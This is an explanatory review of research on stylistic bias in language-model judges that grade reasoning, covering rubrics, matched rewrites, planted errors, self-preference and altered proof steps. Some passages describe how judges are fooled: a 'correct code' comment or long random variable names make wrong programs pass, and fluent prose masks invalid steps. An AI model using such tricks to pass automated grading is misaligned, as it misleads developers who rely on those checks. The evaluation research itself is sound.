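# Stylistic bias in language models that grade the readability and coherence of reasoning

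## How language models grade readability and coherence

A language model judge is a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores or compares texts. Developers use judges to grade answers, student essays and, increasingly, reasoning, such as a worked solution in mathematics, a legal analysis, a research proposal, or a chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Readability and coherence are common grading criteria. Both depend partly on how the author writes, so a judge can reward good prose when the developer meant to reward good thinking. Stylistic bias is a systematic change in a judge's score that is caused by style and not justified by the criterion. Style here means wording, length, layout, tone and order of presentation, with the content held fixed.

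Model judges are most useful where no answer key exists. A program can compare "80 km/h" with a stored answer, but no stored answer can show whether a legal analysis is coherent. Even in mathematics, an answer key checks only the final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark in which as many as 51.8% of the correct answers to one set of olympiad-level problems had invalid reasoning. People could grade this reasoning, but slowly and at some expense. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had a model judge 13,500 chains of thought for about $12. Judges are needed even more for research proposals because models produce ideas far faster than anyone can test them, as Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. The judge's ranking therefore helps determine which ideas get tested.

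### From text to score

Suppose the question is how fast a train travels if it covers 60 km in 45 minutes. Here are three solutions:

- **Terse and correct:** 45 min = ¾ h. 60 ÷ ¾ = 80 km/h.
- **Tidy and wrong:** First, we convert the time to hours: 45 minutes is 0.45 hours. Next, we divide the distance by the time: 60 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 133. The train therefore travels at about 133 km/h.
- **Disordered and correct:** 80 km/h, because 20 times 4. The 20 is 60 over 3. There are three quarter-hours in 45 minutes, I should have said, and four in an hour.

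To grade readability and coherence, a developer first writes a rubric that lists the criteria and describes each score level. The developer then gives a language model, called the judge, a prompt containing the rubric, the question, one solution, and sometimes the correct answer. The judge returns a score for each criterion. A program averages these scores across the criteria and many solutions to produce a result for the model that wrote the solutions.

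Pathak and colleagues' pipeline follows this pattern closely. Their judge, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the full response, the correct answer and a rubric. It gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for faithfulness (internal consistency), coherence, utility (whether each step helps) and factuality (whether the claims are accurate and fit the problem). The overall reasoning score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average of (s − 1)/4 over the four criteria, where s is the score on each criterion.

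An average like this can hide important differences between solutions. If the judge gives the terse solution 3 for coherence and 5 for everything else, the result is 0.875. The tidy wrong solution might get 5 for faithfulness and coherence but 2 for utility and factuality, for a result of 0.625. If the judge raises those two low scores to 4 because the solution is neat, the wrong solution also gets 0.875 and ties with the right one.

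Pathak and colleagues had ten people grade 500 chains of thought to check the judge's scores. The judge came within one point of the human score 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is decent agreement, but one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, because two raters picking scores at random would be that close 52% of the time. Only one person graded each chain, so the study could not measure how often two people would agree.

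A pointwise judge scores one text at a time on a scale, while a pairwise judge sees two texts and chooses the better one. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), pairwise judging has drawn attention for evaluating models and for training them on AI feedback. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) let the judge answer A, B or tie.

A side-by-side comparison gives the judge something to measure a text against, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that its verdicts match people's better than separate scores do. But the judge's choices can be circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so ranking N texts takes on the order of N² comparisons instead of N scores. The order of the two texts can also affect the verdict, so careful developers run each comparison in both orders.

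Language models also seem more easily swayed by style when they compare answers in pairs than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distractor features, surface attributes that the judge favours, to weaker answers. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Some of that gap may arise because rating scales are coarse, so a bias large enough to reverse a close choice can still leave a score of 4 unchanged.

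### What each criterion should reward

Readability is how easily the intended reader can take in a text. The terse solution is easy for an engineer to read but harder for a ten-year-old, who may need to see why 45 minutes is three quarters of an hour. Measuring readability without readers is hard, and the available methods can contradict each other. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) used six open-weight models to score every abstract from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, between 1987 and 2024. The models' readability scores stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then rose sharply. Classical readability formulas, which penalise features such as long words and long sentences, showed a sustained decline over the same period. The paper's explanation is that the models respond to the surface fluency of AI writing assistants.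 That is plausible, but neither method tests the abstracts on their intended readers, and the disagreement alone cannot show which method is wrong.

Legibility is readability applied to a chain of thought, but with a lower bar, since it only requires that a person can follow the reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4 in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They state that the score does not measure the quality or correctness of the reasoning, so a confused chain that explores wrong paths can still be legible.

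Reasoning is valid if each step follows from what came before. In the tidy solution, the only invalid step is the conversion of 45 minutes to 0.45 hours. The arithmetic after it is correct but uses that wrong number. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing validity with mechanical checks where possible, such as redoing the arithmetic, rather than asking whether a chain of reasoning looks plausible.

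Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together, but some rubrics use the word to mean smooth flow and others to mean logical connection. Lee and Hockenmaier define the logical sense, calling a step coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. Their example of an incoherent step adds 42 to 16 when nothing has explained where the 42 came from. Such a step may still be valid, because a reader could work out the missing premise from the question. They note that many existing works treat coherence as a subtype of validity, and that judgments of coherence are more subjective than judgments of their other criteria because people disagree about which obvious steps an author may skip.

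The three train solutions should therefore score quite differently from one criterion to the next:

| Criterion | Terse, correct | Tidy, wrong | Disordered, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Validity | High | Low: one false step | High |
| Coherence as logical connection | High | High: each number has a stated origin | Low: numbers come before their origin |
| Coherence as smooth flow | Middling | High | Low |
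| Readability | Depends on the reader | High | Low |
| Legibility | High | High | Fairly high: a patient reader gets there |

The judge is right to give the tidy solution high marks for coherence. The mistake would be for the judge to also give it a high mark for validity, or for the developer to treat the coherence score as evidence of sound reasoning.

Published rubrics can combine logic and fluency in one score, which makes the score easy to misread. *Lang2Act* (Xiong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about document images, used a judge model to grade chains of thought from one to five stars. The first criterion in its prompt is "Coherence (Reasoning Logic & Fluency)", which covers whether the chain is "logically sound, structured, and easy to follow". One star means disjointed or confusing, three means readable but with leaps, and five means perfectly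 smooth and logical.

The tidy wrong solution is easy to follow but not logically sound, so one judge could defend giving it five stars and another two. The terse solution fits the description "readable but with leaps" fairly well, so it would get three stars although nothing in it is wrong. If someone rewrote it with a "first" and a "therefore" and the judge added two stars, the rubric would justify the increase. That would be hard to call bias, because bias depends on what the criterion gives judges reason to reward, and this criterion explicitly rewards fluency.

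Pathak and colleagues' definition also mixes fluency with logic, though to a lesser degree. Steps should "flow smoothly" and show "clear logical progression", and the judge deducts points for both abrupt transitions and missing connecting logic. Rubrics for human raters mix the two as well. In *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two specialists to rate the readability of chains of thought from 0 to 5 and to ignore whether the final answer was right, but the top score requires reasoning that is both fluent and logically coherent. Human scores on such a rubric don't measure readability alone, which limits their use as a standard for judges.

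### Two ways for style to mislead a judge

A judge may give higher scores for style that doesn't help readers. Headings and bold type on the two-line train calculation would be an example, if people found the plain version just as easy. But if readers understand the spelled-out version faster, a judge is right to score it higher for readability. Soumik collected human choices on some of the pairs given to the judges, to separate bias from a real advantage in readability. The human baseline is the rate at which people prefer the same style on the same texts.

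Spillover is a different fault, in which style changes the score for another criterion, such as correctness or logic. It is a fault even if human readers show the same bias. A solution that converts 45 minutes to 0.45 hours is wrong even if every reader prefers it for its tidiness, so tidiness should not raise its validity score.

Spillover is harder to see when one prompt covers several criteria. The verdict on one criterion can change for the same response depending on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that each added criterion creates more ways for it to occur. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore gave its language model judges one criterion per request in its main setting.

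High correlations between criteria are weak evidence that a judge isn't assessing them separately. In Pathak and colleagues' data, the scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality correlated with each of them at only 0.35 to 0.61. The three closely correlated scores may reflect a single overall impression. But the correlations are across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, and a model that contradicts itself on a benchmark probably also takes unnecessary steps there, so the qualities themselves may be correlated. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that changes the style while keeping the reasoning the same.

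### Measuring the effect

The basic tool is the matched rewrite, a second version of a text with the same content in a different style. For pointwise judging, the measure is the difference between the two scores. In Ji and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified:

Δ = J(styled version) − J(original version)

J is the judge's score, and any background material in the prompt stays the same for both versions. If the terse train solution gets 3 for validity and a fluent rewrite of it gets 5, Δ is +2, and all of it is spillover. If style doesn't affect the judge's scores, Δ will be near zero. However, the average Δ is also zero when a style adds a point to half the texts and removes one from the other half. Averaging the absolute values of Δ avoids this cancellation, but it also counts random variation between runs of the same judge.

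For pairwise judging the measure is a difference between two rates:

b = P(styled version wins) − P(plain version wins)

Soumik uses b, the share of comparisons the styled version wins minus the share the plain version wins, on pairs whose content should earn a tie, so any nonzero b counts against the judge. It runs from −1 to 1. If the styled version wins 30 of 50 comparisons, the plain version wins 10 and the rest are ties, b is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Twenty wins for the styled version and thirty ties would also give 0.4, so the number of ties is worth reporting. b measures how often a judge prefers one version, not how strongly, so a slight preference for the styled version in every comparison gives a b of 1. When readability is the criterion, the relevant figure is the judge's b minus the readers' b on the same pairs.

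Neither measure works on the terse and tidy train solutions alone, because the two solutions differ in content as well as style. A fair test also needs a tidy version of the correct solution and a terse version of the wrong one. With all four texts, a developer can see how much the judge raises a score for tidiness, how much it lowers a score for the error, and whether the tidiness can make up for the error.

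### Where the bias might come from

There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Judges may have learned to favour length and tone from people, because developers train chat models partly on people's choices between answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that people also lean towards length and tone when they compare texts side by side. A judge may also favour text that resembles its own output, although the preferences Soumik measured did not closely match each judge's own model family. Another possible cause is the halo effect, long known in human examiners, in which one good impression influences every score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for this effect on student essays and halved it by scoring each criterion in a separate request, but found no credible evidence that judges show more of it than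 trained human raters do. A judge may also be unable to check the reasoning and rely instead on how plausible it sounds. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends supplying a reference answer to guard against this. A reference answer of 80 km/h shows that the tidy train solution is wrong, but no such answer is available for a research proposal.

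## Well-written wrong answers in general questions, mathematics and code

An answer with a known error makes a simple test of a judge, because good writing can't make it correct. Two early studies used this test on general questions. Their judges are long out of date, so the studies now matter mostly for their designs and the problems they left open.

### Planted errors in general answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Each of six kinds of answer came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. One kind was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The other two imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with faulty grammar. Most minor errors were invented names or wrong numbers,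 while a major error might be the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

Every version met every other version on every question, in both orders, which makes 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers judged them, and 20 experts with postgraduate degrees judged a sample of 200. The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Ratings start at 1000, and the expected score of version A against version B is

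E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a version's rating and a tie counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points therefore means an expected score of 64%.

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
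| Faulty grammar, no factual errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated answers with major errors 90 Elo points above correct answers with bad grammar, which gives the erroneous answers an expected score of 63%. Experts rated the correct but ungrammatical answers 216 points higher, for an expected score of 78%. Claude-1, like GPT-4, rated the answers with major errors higher, and crowd workers rated the two almost equally.

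GPT-4 also preferred 100-word answers with several minor errors to correct 50-word answers, while the experts saw little difference between them. This is weaker evidence of bias because the judges' instructions included considering the level of detail, and a 50-word answer has less detail.

GPT-4 also wrote each version from scratch instead of editing a shared original, so the ungrammatical answer on stress recommends different things from the correct one. The human ratings are limited evidence too. The experts agreed with the crowd barely more than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached 0.51 with each other. Some of the experts' ratings rest on about 28 comparisons, and another panel might have produced rather different ones.

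Wu and Aji then asked GPT-4 about accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate requests. On accuracy alone, the ungrammatical answers had a rating of 1018 and those with major errors 794. The short correct answers also moved ahead of the long ones with minor errors, by 1158 to 993. So GPT-4 could detect many of the errors, but it had given them less weight than language and length when it made a single overall judgment.

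Separate requests did not remove spillover, though. GPT-4 still rated the ungrammatical answers 182 points below the correct ones for accuracy, although neither had factual errors. The experts' gap was 104 points. Factual errors also affected GPT-4's language rating, which fell from 1415 for correct answers to 995 for those with major factual errors.

### Five criteria and one verdict

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied how a judge combines criteria. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They asked the judge for a verdict on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then for an overall verdict, and told it not to mix the criteria.

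Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly give style more weight than correctness.

The correlations don't establish that. Like those in Pathak and colleagues' data, they compare whole models, here from OPT-125M to versions of GPT-4, so models that are better at one quality may also be better at the others. A halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression sets the style score, could also produce the correlations. The study's factor analysis, a method for finding variables that move together, suggests a halo effect. In GPT-4o's individual verdicts, correctness, completeness and style all loaded on one factor at 0.81 to 0.84. The prompt's definitions also overlap, because "correctness" included being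 free of typos and following any style instructions.

The style score also may not have measured style as the prompt defined it. The criterion was a varied, conversational answer without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Yet a sample answer from the model that the judges ranked first for style opens with "What a fantastic idea!", continues through a series of headed lists and ends by wishing the user luck.

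A second experiment changed the top model's answers and measured how much of its benchmark score it lost, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Repetitive vocabulary lowered the score by 8%, one wrong fact per answer by 13%, compression by 63% and sarcasm by 96%. These losses are hard to compare because the changes differ greatly in size. In the published example, the wrong fact is a reversed instruction in one bullet point of a long answer. For the sarcastic version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the whole text to be as rude and jeering as possible, which directly violates a criterion that asks for a friendly tone. The compressed version also lost explanation that a reader might want. The experiment shows that a judge can leave most of a score intact when every answer contains a planted error, but it can't show how many errors a pleasant tone can offset.

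### When the weaker model is right

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because an answer key settles which solutions end in the right answer. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), Stephan, Zhu and colleagues used eight open models both to solve problems and to judge the solutions. Their result tables cover models from Gemma 2 2B, with two billion parameters, to Qwen 2.5 72B. The problems came from three datasets:

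- **GSM8K:** 1,319 school word problems.
- **AQUA-RAT:** 254 multiple-choice questions in algebra and arithmetic.
- **MATH:** 1,516 competition problems from the two hardest levels.

Each judge saw a problem and two worked solutions, but not the correct answer, and marked the first, the second, both or neither as correct. The researchers ran all 36 pairings of the eight models, including each model with itself, in both orders.

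The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the right verdict 90% of the time on GSM8K, 74% on AQUA-RAT and 61% on MATH. The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and had the most trouble when both were wrong. When exactly one was correct, Llama 3.1 70B was right 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Those averages conceal a large difference, which appears when the cases are sorted by which model was right. These are some of the results with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

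| Right solution from | Wrong solution from | Dataset | Verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | 1,655 | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | 26 | 42.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | 20 | 15.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 20 | 15.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 62 | 14.5% |

The judges nearly always agreed with the generally stronger model when it was right, but their accuracy was often below 20% when only the weaker model was right. Across all pairings, the gap in ability between the two models explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models mislead the judges by writing more convincingly.

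The last three rows show this judge's lowest accuracy, but they are based on very few verdicts. An accuracy of 15% on 20 verdicts is three correct verdicts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. The first row has more verdicts than MATH has problems, so the counts seem to include both orders of each pair, and the 20 verdicts probably cover only about ten pairs of solutions. The overall trend is much better supported than any single low figure.

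Low accuracy could also come from the judge answering "both correct", its most common verdict, rather than choosing the wrong solution. That would still be a serious mistake, but a different one from rejecting the right solution because of its style.

The cases are also unusual. Gemma 2 2B got 27% on AQUA-RAT, where guessing among five options would get 20%. Many of its right answers must be lucky, and a judge that read the reasoning carefully might fairly reject them. In the last row, the wrong solution came from the judge's own model. Llama 3.1 70B may have solved the problem again, made the same mistake, and marked the other answer wrong without being influenced by style.

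### Can style alone predict the verdict?

To support their explanation, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdict from surface features of the two solutions. They used either word frequencies, weighted so that words found in most texts count for less, or sequences of 5 to 13 parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, which discard the words. The classifiers were right about 70% to 75% of the time. They took this to indicate that the models judge, to a large degree, independently of the reasoning.

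The paper's appendix shows that half or more of the verdicts were "both correct", so a program that ignored the solutions and always gave that answer would be right at least half the time. That is a higher baseline for the 70% than the 25% that random guessing among four verdicts would give.

| Judge | Always "both correct" | Best from parts of speech | Best from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
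| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.9% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.2% | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.6% | 70.2% | 72.3% |

The surface features therefore add about 15 to 26 percentage points of accuracy over constant guessing, removing between a third and a half of its errors. This gain is much smaller than the claim "70% of verdicts depend on style" would suggest.

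Some of the gain probably comes from content. Word frequencies can reveal that a problem is about probability or triangles, and possibly even its final answer. They can also help a classifier recognise easy school problems, on which "both correct" is usually the right verdict. Parts of speech are a better measure of style and predict the verdicts only 2 to 4 points less well, but they can also distinguish a short sum from a long competition proof. There may also be leakage, because each problem appears in dozens of comparisons. If the researchers divided the verdicts at random, the same solutions could have appeared in both the training and test data.

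A larger problem is that style can predict correctness itself. Strong models have recognisable habits and are usually right, so a classifier could partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts from style. The evidence lacks a comparison with how well the same classifiers predict the answer key. If they predicted it equally well, the predictability of the verdicts would not be evidence of how the judges reached them. A more direct test would rewrite the weaker model's correct solution in the stronger model's prose, keeping the content the same, and check whether the verdicts change.

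### Is it wrong to trust the stronger model?

A judge that can't check a solution still has to give a verdict, and trusting the model that is usually right is a sensible way to guess. On MATH, Llama 3.1 70B solves 47.1% of the problems and Gemma 2 2B solves 7.2%. If their errors were independent, Llama would be the one that was right in

0.471 × 0.928 / (0.471 × 0.928 + 0.072 × 0.529) ≈ 92%

of the cases where only one of them was. A judge that always sided with Llama would be right in 92% of these cases, and wrong in every case where Gemma had the better solution. Very low accuracy on the exceptions is what this strategy produces.

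The strategy works well for ranking models but badly for grading a particular solution. In Stephan and colleagues' data, the large judges consistently chose more answers from the better model of a pair, and the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs. But accepting the judge's choice of answer improved on the better model alone by only 0.9 percentage points on average with Qwen 2.5 14B as judge, and 0.3 with Llama 3.1 70B. On average, accepting the judge's choice was no better than having the judge's model solve the problem too and taking a majority vote.

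When a grader is meant to judge validity, guessing from who probably wrote the solution is still a fault, even if the guess is sensible. The developer wanted to know whether these particular steps follow, but learns only that the text resembles a good solver's work. A weak model trained to write like a strong one would benefit from the same guess.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the reasonable part of such a preference from the harmful part. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders, on mathematics, factual questions and code. All of the tasks had checkable answers. Two of their measures use only the cases where exactly one answer is right:

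- **Legitimate share:** when the judge prefers its own answer, how often that answer is the right one.
- **Harmful share:** when the judge's own answer is the wrong one, how often the judge prefers it anyway.

For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the legitimate share was about 97% and the harmful share 86%. Both can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose the judge's own answer is the right one in 950 of 1,000 such cases. If it prefers its own answer in 900 of those 950 and in 43 of the other 50, the legitimate share is 900/943, or 95%, and the harmful share is 43/50, or 86%. Most of a strong model's preference for its own answers is justified, but it still usually prefers them when they are wrong.

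The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average over the seven opponents. The harmful share was 100% against each of five opponents, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Some of the 100% figures probably rest on few problems, since the five include some very weak models that would seldom have been right where Qwen2.5-72B was wrong.

In these comparisons the judge had to give its verdict without any written reasoning. When the judges could reason first, the harmful share on mathematics fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 21% for Llama-3.3-70B. This fits the idea that judges rely on a general impression when they haven't checked the work, and it is encouraging for newer judges, many of which reason at length by default.

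It is also unclear how much of the harmful part of self-preference comes from the judge's own style, because a judge that can't solve a problem will tend to misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers on self-preference and added a control group of answers matched for outcome. The judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects lost statistical significance.

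### Code that looks more elaborate

The mathematics studies compared solutions that differed in many ways at once. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, came much closer to a matched rewrite by altering programs without changing what they do. For each of five languages, they collected 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, each with one correct and one incorrect human solution, and removed the comments from the solutions. The judge received the problem and one program, reasoned about it, and decided whether the program was correct. Since the altered programs run the same way, any systematic shift in the verdicts is spillover.

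One change to the Python programs replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and another added the comment "correct code" at the top. The figures below show how many percentage points each change added to the share of programs that the judge marked correct.

| Judge | Random names, right programs | Random names, wrong programs | "Correct code", right programs | "Correct code", wrong programs |
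|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | +7.7 | +7.5 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +4.6 | +11.7 | +8.4 | +11.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +8.8 | +11.7 | +18.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.0 | +1.6 | +34.3 | +25.4 |

A two-word comment had a larger effect than the new names in nearly every case. Comments that described the wrong task had the opposite effect, cutting GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Comments that credited the program to an expert had a much smaller effect. This loosely agrees with an earlier result from Feuer and colleagues, who added reputable references to a model's answers to try to raise the score GPT-4o-mini gave them, but the score fell by almost half.

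Moon and colleagues then varied the length of the names, with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging Python programs. Random one-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, but longer ones made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The researchers also inserted working but uncalled functions from other contest problems. Adding one function had no consistent effect across judges and languages. With eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of the correct Python programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the incorrect ones, up from 37%. Most of this change does not show up in its average accuracy over both kinds, which fell by less than four points.

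The paper suggests that a judge may take long names and extra code as signs of sophistication. A simpler possible explanation is that random names make a program harder to follow and unused functions add more to read, so the judge may miss the bug and accept the program by default. That would also explain why the share of "correct" verdicts usually rose more for wrong programs than for right ones. Neither explanation obviously predicts the result for single-letter names, and the experiments don't show which is right. They do show that judges don't reward only good writing, since few programmers would consider a variable name like "qkzlpbsidmsm" an improvement.

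Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict helped somewhat. Random variable names then increased the share of wrong programs judged "correct" by 7.4 points, down from 11.7. But the judge's average accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. If a developer can run the program against real tests, variable names don't affect the result.

### What newer judges change

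All the named judges in these experiments, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, are now outdated, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current models. Newer work confirms that judging difficult material is still hard, but it provides less evidence about whether style is the cause.

More recent evidence from mathematics uses proofs instead of school problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a judge without a reference solution gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. Of the 20 largest disagreements, which the researchers inspected, 16 (80%) involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors. That share needs to be compared with the share of all model-written proofs that were polished. If most were, polish would be common among the disagreements whether or not it caused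 them. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports similar leniency with university-level proofs, where judges were reluctant to give a zero to anything mathematically coherent, even if it was irrelevant to the problem. It looks very much as if coherence influenced the judges' scores for correctness, although this evidence comes from a qualitative reading of cases, not a controlled rewrite.

For code, the main worry with older judges was that they accepted bad code, but the newest results show that some current ones are far too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

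Language models still have difficulty choosing the better of two acceptable programs. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with the benchmark's labels in only 53% to 63% of the comparisons where its verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, depending on the kind of task. The range for GPT-4o was 54% to 64%. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests code judges on further cues, such as long explanations and professional-sounding remarks about readability or performance.

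## Reasoning chains with altered steps or added cues

A solution can read smoothly even when its reasoning is incoherent, because one false step rarely affects the prose around it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, describe such text as locally fluent but globally incoherent. To test whether judges can distinguish fluency from coherence, researchers either introduce a logical error without changing the surrounding prose or add text that leaves the logic intact.

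### One false step in a correct solution

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) altered reasoning chains to break their logic. They used 450 solutions from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels for single steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. People had marked every step in these 450 solutions as correct and useful, and the median solution has 13 steps.

A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but did not follow from the earlier steps. Some rewrites changed a number or an operation, for example from "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Others applied the wrong rule or made an unjustified assumption. In the train problem, an equivalent change would be to convert 45 minutes to 0.45 hours and leave the rest of the solution unchanged.

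The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In one task, the judge saw the solution only as far as the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, harder task, it saw the whole solution and gave the number of the first faulty step, or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

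| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: altered steps rejected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: correct steps rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: correct solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: right step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

In the single-step task, all three judges caught 79.8% of the altered steps. So these judges can spot most plausible but false steps when they know which step to check. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most, but it also rejected almost 30% of the correct steps, which makes o4-mini the better judge overall.

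Whole solutions were much harder to judge. Even o4-mini flagged 40% of the solutions that had no known error. If half of a batch contained an error, about 30% of the solutions it flagged would be sound. When the judges named the wrong step, they tended to choose one too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

Longer solutions produce more false alarms because they have more steps to reject. A judge that wrongly rejects 10.4% of steps, independently, would flag 1 − (1 − 0.104)^13, or about 76%, of correct 13-step solutions. The actual rate is 40%, so either o4-mini wrongly rejects steps less often when it reads the whole solution, or its false alarms cluster in certain solutions. Some of these alarms may be justified, since a step can be correct and useful without stating everything it depends on.

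The steps that o4-mini missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught, and more phrases such as "let" and "just need". Mittal and Arike suggest that the judge can check symbols against earlier steps but must rely on plausibility when a step is mostly words. That may be right, but the comparison includes only 36 missed steps, and wordy steps probably make different kinds of claims from symbolic ones.

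Some of the rewritten steps may also have remained valid. Part of the evidence that the rewrites broke the logic is that the judges usually rejected them, which is circular in a test of judges. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence because people planted the errors and two annotators graded the results. Its benchmark has 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, graded from 0 to 7. The annotators agreed well (a weighted kappa of 0.76), and none of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades as closely. The sample is small, but it suggests that newer models still miss errors in difficult proofs. *QEDBENCH* describes a cruder failure, in which judges rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems.

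### Missing steps

Mittal and Arike also deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps at random. A 13-step solution loses six steps in the 70% version. The judges then scored each solution from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning it needs. The rubric comes from Emmons and colleagues, who score coverage separately from legibility.

The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which for this purpose also saw the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

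| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Every judge gave higher scores than the reference at every deletion level. The judges were also poor at telling which solutions were more complete. At 70% deletion, the rank correlation between their scores and the reference was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Mittal and Arike conclude that judges treat surface coherence as evidence of completeness.

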